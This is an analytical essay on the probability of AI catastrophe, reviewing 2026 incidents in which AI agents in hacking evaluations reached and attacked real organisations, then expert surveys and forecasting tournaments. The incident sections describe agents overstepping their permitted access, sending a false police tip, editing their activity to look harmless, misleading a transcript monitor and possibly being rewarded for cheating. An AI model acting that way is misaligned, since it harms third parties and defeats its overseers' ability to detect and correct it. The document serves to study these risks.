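This is a good defence of releasing a particular model, but the claim that every route will fail covers every model anyone will build, including those whose makers test badly or not at all. If ten models each pass the test in the example, and their 4.8 percent chances of having the dangerous skill are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of them has it. Models from the same developer have much in common, which would lower that figure, but each new generation is also more capable, so the 20 percent starting estimate would have to rise.

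## Incidents in which AI systems got out or were misused

Some tests of AI models have led to break-ins. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models under evaluation had left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The reviewers found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

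In each case Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional target. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic therefore thought the fault lay mainly in the test set-up. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the models did not "escape". That is fair if escaping means defeating a barrier, but what they did was still breakout of the mildest degree.

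In September Anthropic partly withdrew its explanation. Its fuller assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed, and brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. The company also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the most worrying case and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real changed its behaviour very little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models as reckless and biased towards conclusions that let them carry on with the task. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both accounts can be true,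 since an open connection explains how Claude could reach real companies but not why it kept attacking them.

### From six runs to a rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one such event in another 100,000 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^100,000 ≈ 98.6 percent

But the runs were not independent. Irregular had built all the tests in question, and they shared a fault. The four runs that hit one organisation did so because its name happened to match that of the fictional target. The result depends heavily on what one chooses to count:

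| What counts as one event | Events | Per 100,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 100,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run that attacked a real organisation | 6 | 4.3 | 98.6% |
| An organisation attacked | 3 | 2.1 | 88% |
| A fault shared by the tests | 1 | 0.7 | 51% |

None of these is a good forecast. If Anthropic has fixed the fault, the old runs are a poor guide to the next 100,000, and if someone repeats the fault, thousands of runs could be exposed at once.

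The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, because the larger collection includes a great deal of work unrelated to hacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a far higher rate. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them (8 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its permitted scope. These runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge,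 and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

These rates do not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles. Developers also run them many thousands of times, with safeguards reduced. A request for help with a spreadsheet involves none of these conditions. According to Anthropic, the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July.

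AI agents have taken other kinds of unauthorised action, though. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to. It also cites a survey by the company Salt Security, in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an AI agent had taken unauthorised action in the past year. That figure includes suspicions as well as confirmed incidents, and the survey cannot show what proportion of agents' actions went wrong.

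### Recorded misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check them. Anthropic noticed the campaign after some organisations had already been breached, then banned the accounts and warned the victims.

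Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts only because the attackers were using its own service and not a downloaded model. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) mentions two other campaigns, one by a China-linked group and one against South Korean banks. Both used ARTEX, a framework for building AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses.

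That article is mainly about an accident with the same framework. On 30 October 2026, WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, found that somebody had been taking customer records from one of its internal systems. A security researcher then came forward and explained that an ARTEX agent had left its test environment. To WorkOS, this had looked like any other break-in. The accident involved one researcher rather than a leading AI company, so fixes at Anthropic and OpenAI would not have prevented it.

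### What the incidents refute

AI systems have left their intended limits, even after a developer had been alerted and had tightened security. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July incident and announced new protections on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September another OpenAI agent gained internet access that it was not supposed to have, and that the company paused training again.

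The incidents do not refute the claim that no route leads to catastrophe. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents in its four incidents. Axios makes a similar point about OpenAI's models, which also seem to have been trying to complete their test. Breaking into a company to get a better score doesn't show that a system could keep what it took while people tried to get it back.

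The incidents may still indirectly affect how likely a catastrophe seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a route to catastrophe is open, and that incidents like those of 2026 would be 90 percent likely if it were. If they think careless test design would make such incidents 60 percent likely even with no open route, their estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. If they had thought such incidents just 10 percent likely with no open route, it should rise to 50 percent. People who confidently predicted that no such incidents would happen therefore have the most reason to change their minds.

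### Warnings or repaired failures

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, whose argument that ruin is likely appeared earlier, calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". On this reading, the models did what pessimists had predicted but did little enough harm that people can learn from it, and more capable models will do worse. Others see ordinary, fixable engineering failures. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts trace both companies' incidents to preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments.

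Considerable evidence supports the second reading. Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the activity on their systems. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of resulting harm. The most serious attempt, to slip malicious code into a public software project, failed because a human maintainer refused to accept the code. Anthropic has since built monitors that block such actions as they happen, and in its tests they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

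People were better at containing these incidents than at noticing them. AISI's alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of them from May or June, which the company did not discover or disclose until months later. An agent pursuing something more harmful would have had those months to do it.

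A failure that nobody notices may also be worse than one that goes unrepaired, because training can reinforce it. Companies often train models by having a program grade their work and rewarding high scores. In one of the cases Forlini describes, a model took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the automated grader did not consistently flag this. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, suspects that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating in the same way, which would make further cheating more likely.

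Agents that hide their actions would be harder to notice and contain. Claude did not try to hide evidence in Anthropic's four incidents, but in AISI's, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after its code had been challenged in public. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's transcript afterwards. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, itself an AI system, to conclude that the targets were simulated. The known incidents probably include too few agents that were good at hiding, since people are less likely to find those.

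Defenders have so far dealt with every incident they found, but that is the most that can be said for the reassuring reading. AISI itself adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The published totals can't show whether such incidents are becoming rarer or more serious, because the companies started looking much harder after July. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A jump of that size must be at least partly due to the increased searching.

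### What a clean record is worth

In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is only mildly reassuring, because a scan can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four incidents now known because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

Even a very large search that finds no severe cases can't rule out rare ones. Suppose Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts missed nothing, and the transcripts contained no case worse than the four. By the rule of three, and assuming the transcripts are independent, the true rate of worse cases could still be as high as 1 in 160 million. At that rate, a billion similar transcripts a year would contain about six worse cases.

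No record of past incidents could include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the argument that colliders are safe because the Earth has survived. Some philosophers reply that survival must still be some evidence of safety. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

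Suppose Leslie is right, and years without catastrophe count as ordinary evidence. There have been only about four since chatbots came into wide use. If the risk were 1 percent a year, there would be a 96 percent chance of getting through four years safely, and if it were 10 percent a year, there would be a 66 percent chance. The four years therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1. It would take 24 years without catastrophe to favour it by ten to one. (A lasting loss of control that left people alive would be easier to observe, at least once they realised it had happened.)

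Those 24 years would count in full as evidence only if AI systems stayed the same throughout. AISI had allowed its test agents onto the open internet because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its earlier record was accurate but covered less capable systems.

New models can also behave better than old ones. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's checks before releasing Mythos 5 had not revealed the problem, so the company discovered it only after the damage was done.

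A small chance that a new model differs greatly from its predecessor can matter more than the predecessor's whole record. Suppose an old model has completed 10,000 runs without a failure, and its successor has an 80 percent chance of being just as reliable and a 20 percent chance of failing once in every hundred runs. If the old model's failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, then the successor's expected rate is about 22 in 10,000. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the 20 percent chance that the old record no longer applies.

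## What experts and forecasters say the probability is

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so researchers usually ask people to estimate the probability. They have asked AI researchers, economists, the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments).

### The newest surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

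The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers to a question about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The panel considered the question between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for two possible futures. In the slow-progress future, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress future, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

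| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Calculating a single figure for 2100 requires an estimate of how likely each future is. The summary gives no sample size, mean or spread for these answers. The question also counts only deaths, so it leaves out a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

The panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert estimated a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

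*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming figures from 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Even with practical safeguards, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

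In this study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an outcome could meet this definition without threatening humanity's survival.

The two panels' estimates are still hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. LEAP's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance of even a 50-death or $100 billion event by 2031. The 18 risks overlap, which lowers the total, and the other panel used a broader definition of catastrophe that includes intangible harms. Experiments on support theory also showed that people tend to give a higher total when they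 judge an outcome in parts, as that panel did with 24 parts, than when they judge a single event, as LEAP's experts did.

The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave higher figures still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, attendees' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, with the median answer in the 40–60 percent band. AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent to a similar question in 2023. The gap may partly reflect advances in AI since then and the Harvard question's added condition that AI development continue unimpeded. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about the danger, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts think.

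### How wording changes the answer

The 2023 figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Nearly all of them estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received one of three more specific questions, chosen at random.

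| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

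Two of these results cannot both be right. Researchers asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median probability of 10 percent, while those asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general gave 5 percent. The first event is one case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular danger to mind.

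The answers also varied widely, which the medians don't show. The 1,321 answers about AI advances in general had a mean of 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. It would be accurate to report that the typical researcher said 5 percent, that the average was 16 percent, or that nearly half said at least 10 percent.

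Answers to the same question can also change from year to year. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, compared with 38 percent in 2023. The mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent. Grace and colleagues also cite a different team's 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, in which the median was 2 percent.

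Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they put the same chance on automating every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be fairly close. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap.

The largest effect of wording appeared in a survey of the public, which readers discuss under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People's estimates of extinction risk were roughly a million times lower when they gave them as odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they gave them as percentages. A percentage may lead people to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries.

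AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies that the people answering in odds had also seen examples of rare events, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and that the effect had appeared only once, as far as AI Impacts knew. Someone who meant one in a million would presumably enter 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. These objections are fair, and they make it unlikely that every researcher who answered 5 percent meant a tiny number. It is not yet known whether experts would give much lower figures if they answered in odds, but a fairly cheap experiment could settle it.

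### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tried to find out whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, explains that participants went through four stages, working in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and prizes for good arguments.

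Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years) and the chance that it would cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left).

| Median estimate | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
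| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts' median is imprecise because there were so few of them. Grace and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for the experts' median and 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters'. Four years later, LEAP used the same definition of catastrophe. Its experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress, close to the figure from the tournament's superforecasters, and at 10 percent with rapid progress, close to the figure from the tournament's AI experts.

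Sceptics in the tournament, like the RAND team, argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Those who were more worried argued that only one of many possible methods might need to work.

The superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but that explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, participants gave new estimates assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

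In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument hardly changed any participant's mind. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating their beliefs on the evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, especially when no result will embarrass them soon. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

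Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said they missed live conversation, and another said they never felt connected to a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Months of structured discussion again brought the two groups little closer together, so the format was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

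### How well the two groups predicted AI progress

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of these questions were about AI. They covered scores on three standard tests of language models and when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

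| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts had given them 24.6 percent. The four errors are related, though, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have been wrong on all of them.

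Across all the resolved questions, which included some on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

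The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Neither side can therefore use accuracy to show that it is right about extinction, whether superforecasters point to their tournament results or AI experts point to their lead on four AI questions.

The superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when told to assume that general AI would arrive by 2070, so faster progress than they expected should raise their original estimate. By their conditional estimates, however, the chance of extinction by 2100 would still be only about 1 percent. Test scores don't address their separate doubt that advanced AI would kill everyone.

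### What named people have said

Public figures often give a probability without specifying an outcome or a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates ranging from 10 percent to almost 100 percent, and warns that the people who gave them may mean different things by "doom". The table below combines some of these estimates with others from interviews and earlier statements.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to | Date |
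|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe, no time limit | Reported 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | "Doom", not further defined | Reported 2025 |
| Nate Soares | Above 90% | Ruin from general AI within our lifetimes | 2022 |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly harms its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 2023 |
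| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | Reported 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined | Reported 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | No number | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Reported 2026 |

The wording for Bengio and Amodei comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The figures for Yampolskiy and Hinton, and LeCun's comparison, come from Axios.

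Hubinger's figure is among the more alarming, even though it looks like one of the lower ones, because it is the chance that everyone dies within ten years. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction only a 1.1 percent chance by 2050. Amodei's range covers any civilisation-scale catastrophe and has no deadline, so a person could accept his highest figure and still think Hubinger's far too high. Christiano's 46 percent covers a still broader range of outcomes. In the same April 2023 post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

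Prominent sceptics give fewer numbers. LeCun considers any figure a wild guess, and said in the interview with Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about extinction. According to Hadshar's summary, Fodor, another sceptic, put the probability of extinction by 2120 at 0.0005 percent, or 1 in 200,000, which is 20,000 times lower than 10 percent.

Lists like this one are a poor guide to how opinion is distributed, because reporters are more likely to ask and quote people with striking views. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *The International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single figure for loss of control. It describes experts as widely divided, with some considering loss of control implausible and others considering it likely enough to need preparation.

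### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether experts disagree about AI mainly over facts, which someone could look up, or over values, where evidence would not help much. They took the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026 and used several language models to break each one into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones.

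This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared nearly every optimistic-pessimistic pair to find premises that could not both be true. They then identified the root disagreements, meaning those that the speakers could not resolve by settling some other point.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
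| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts together make up less than two fifths of the premises but about two thirds of the root disagreements. The speakers talked most about present facts but disagreed about them much less often than that would suggest.

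LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulation by another AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and sees no second chance after an existential failure. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

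Among the speakers, the most common pessimistic scenario was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. They also argued that AI would lack the drives that might lead it to do harm, because it is designed rather than evolved.

The study is limited because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Values could also affect which forecasts people find believable, and a comparison of stated premises would not reveal this. Koçak and colleagues did include unstated premises, though, and they note that the institute's months-long collaboration reached a similar conclusion by having opponents talk to each other. This makes it unlikely that the two sides mainly disagree about whether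 extinction would be bad.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey in 2023, and roughly 15 percent responded. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate concern. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction.

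Better evidence from AI Impacts is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. The result therefore did not come from people with a strong prior interest in the danger. The views of the 85 percent who never replied are still unknown, and some of them may not have replied because they thought the subject was silly.

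The tournament had a more serious selection problem. About 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

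It is also unclear who the experts should be. AI researchers know how models work, but the probability of extinction also depends on biology, warfare and how governments respond. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack both forecasting skill and this wider knowledge. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions, though mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Neither group has shown that it can predict unprecedented events decades ahead.

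Colleagues and employers may influence the answers too. People who work for an AI company have a financial reason to play down its dangers, though some critics suspect them of exaggerating the dangers to make the product sound powerful. Researchers may also prefer to stay close to the prevailing view in their group, whether worried or sceptical. The same could happen among superforecasters, a small community in which many people know one another. The survey evidence on such pressure is limited but mildly reassuring. In 2023 researchers in industry and in universities were similar in that both groups gave medians of at least 5 percent, and seniority made little difference.

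A person's estimate of AI risk may depend as much on their general outlook as on what they know about AI. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. These risks may be connected, but the pattern would also appear if some people expected the world to be more dangerous than others did.

The outcome in the question, "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", also covers futures in which people survive. AI Impacts says that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and that the share of the probability meant for literal extinction may be low. Newspapers that call the result a 5 percent chance of extinction therefore claim more than the researchers did.

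Estimates that appear new can also repeat published figures. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. But 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Reading the same surveys may influence people's estimates in a similar way.

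### Forecasts that nobody can score

We can check a weather forecaster who says "10 percent chance of rain" hundreds of times by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. We can't check estimates of human extinction this way, and even survival would hardly help us tell a low estimate from a moderate one. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 percent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97 percent. Avoiding extinction from AI is therefore only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts'.

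The tournament's organisers tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which people earn more for correctly predicting what the other participants will say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and predicting other people's opinions differs from predicting events. The superforecasters did better at this task because they were better at predicting one another.

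Even careful organisers can misread what a forecasting question measures. After the launch of LEAP, the commenter titotal pointed out that the report had treated the answers to one question as direct probabilities, although the question had asked for a prediction about other people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes the correction.

Smaller events that come before a catastrophe might offer a better test if worried and unworried forecasters expected different ones, but so far they mostly have not. One commenter on the tournament quotes its report as describing "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two sides on 45 shorter-run indicators. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this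 a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

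## How to justify a low probability and compare it with expert opinion

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so readers can judge a low estimate only by the reasoning behind it. A lower estimate needs stronger evidence to support it.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest basis for a probability is a count of past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. A count can also support a very low probability if it covers enough cases. AI companies have hundreds of millions of transcripts of their models at work, but only from existing systems.

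A tested model can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests helps them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. For AI, forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this much weaker, and even a correct estimate would not establish whether people would lose control of such a system.

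That leaves analogy with other cases, which has problems of its own, and judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". People can still check such a number for consistency, because today's estimate has to be the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely the news is. It follows that:

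P(catastrophe) ≥ P(news) × P(catastrophe, given the news)

An example shows how easily very low estimates fail this test. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1 percent chance to a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If it happened, they would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. But 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the estimate they started with. Either the attack would alarm them less than they think, or they never really believed one in a million. (Hickman uses the example to make a different point, that the size of a person's reaction shows how much they had expected the event.)

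Anyone who puts the probability at one in a million can test that estimate. If they can think of news that has a 1 percent chance of arriving and would raise their estimate to 1 percent, their estimate today should be at least one in 10,000.

### The choice of reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Usually, more than one class could fit. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

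For AI, the choice of reference class can determine the estimate. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two classes. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which gives an extinction rate of about 0 percent. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and the earlier species disappeared each time, which gives a rate of about 100 percent.

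Neither record is long enough to justify such extreme figures. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, so s events in n cases give a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next case. The rule gives 1/102, just under 1 percent, for the inventions and 13/14, about 93 percent, for the species. So even the more reassuring class barely supports "under 1 percent" and is far from supporting one in a million.

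Both classes are also poor matches for AI. Nearly all the inventions were tools that did nothing until somebody used them. The earlier species did not design their successors. Some evolved into them, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. Most readers will find the inventions the better match, but to keep their overall estimate below 1 percent, they would have to favor the inventions very heavily. If they take the risk implied by the inventions to be zero and split their confidence between the two classes, they can give the species a weight of no more than about 1.1 percent.

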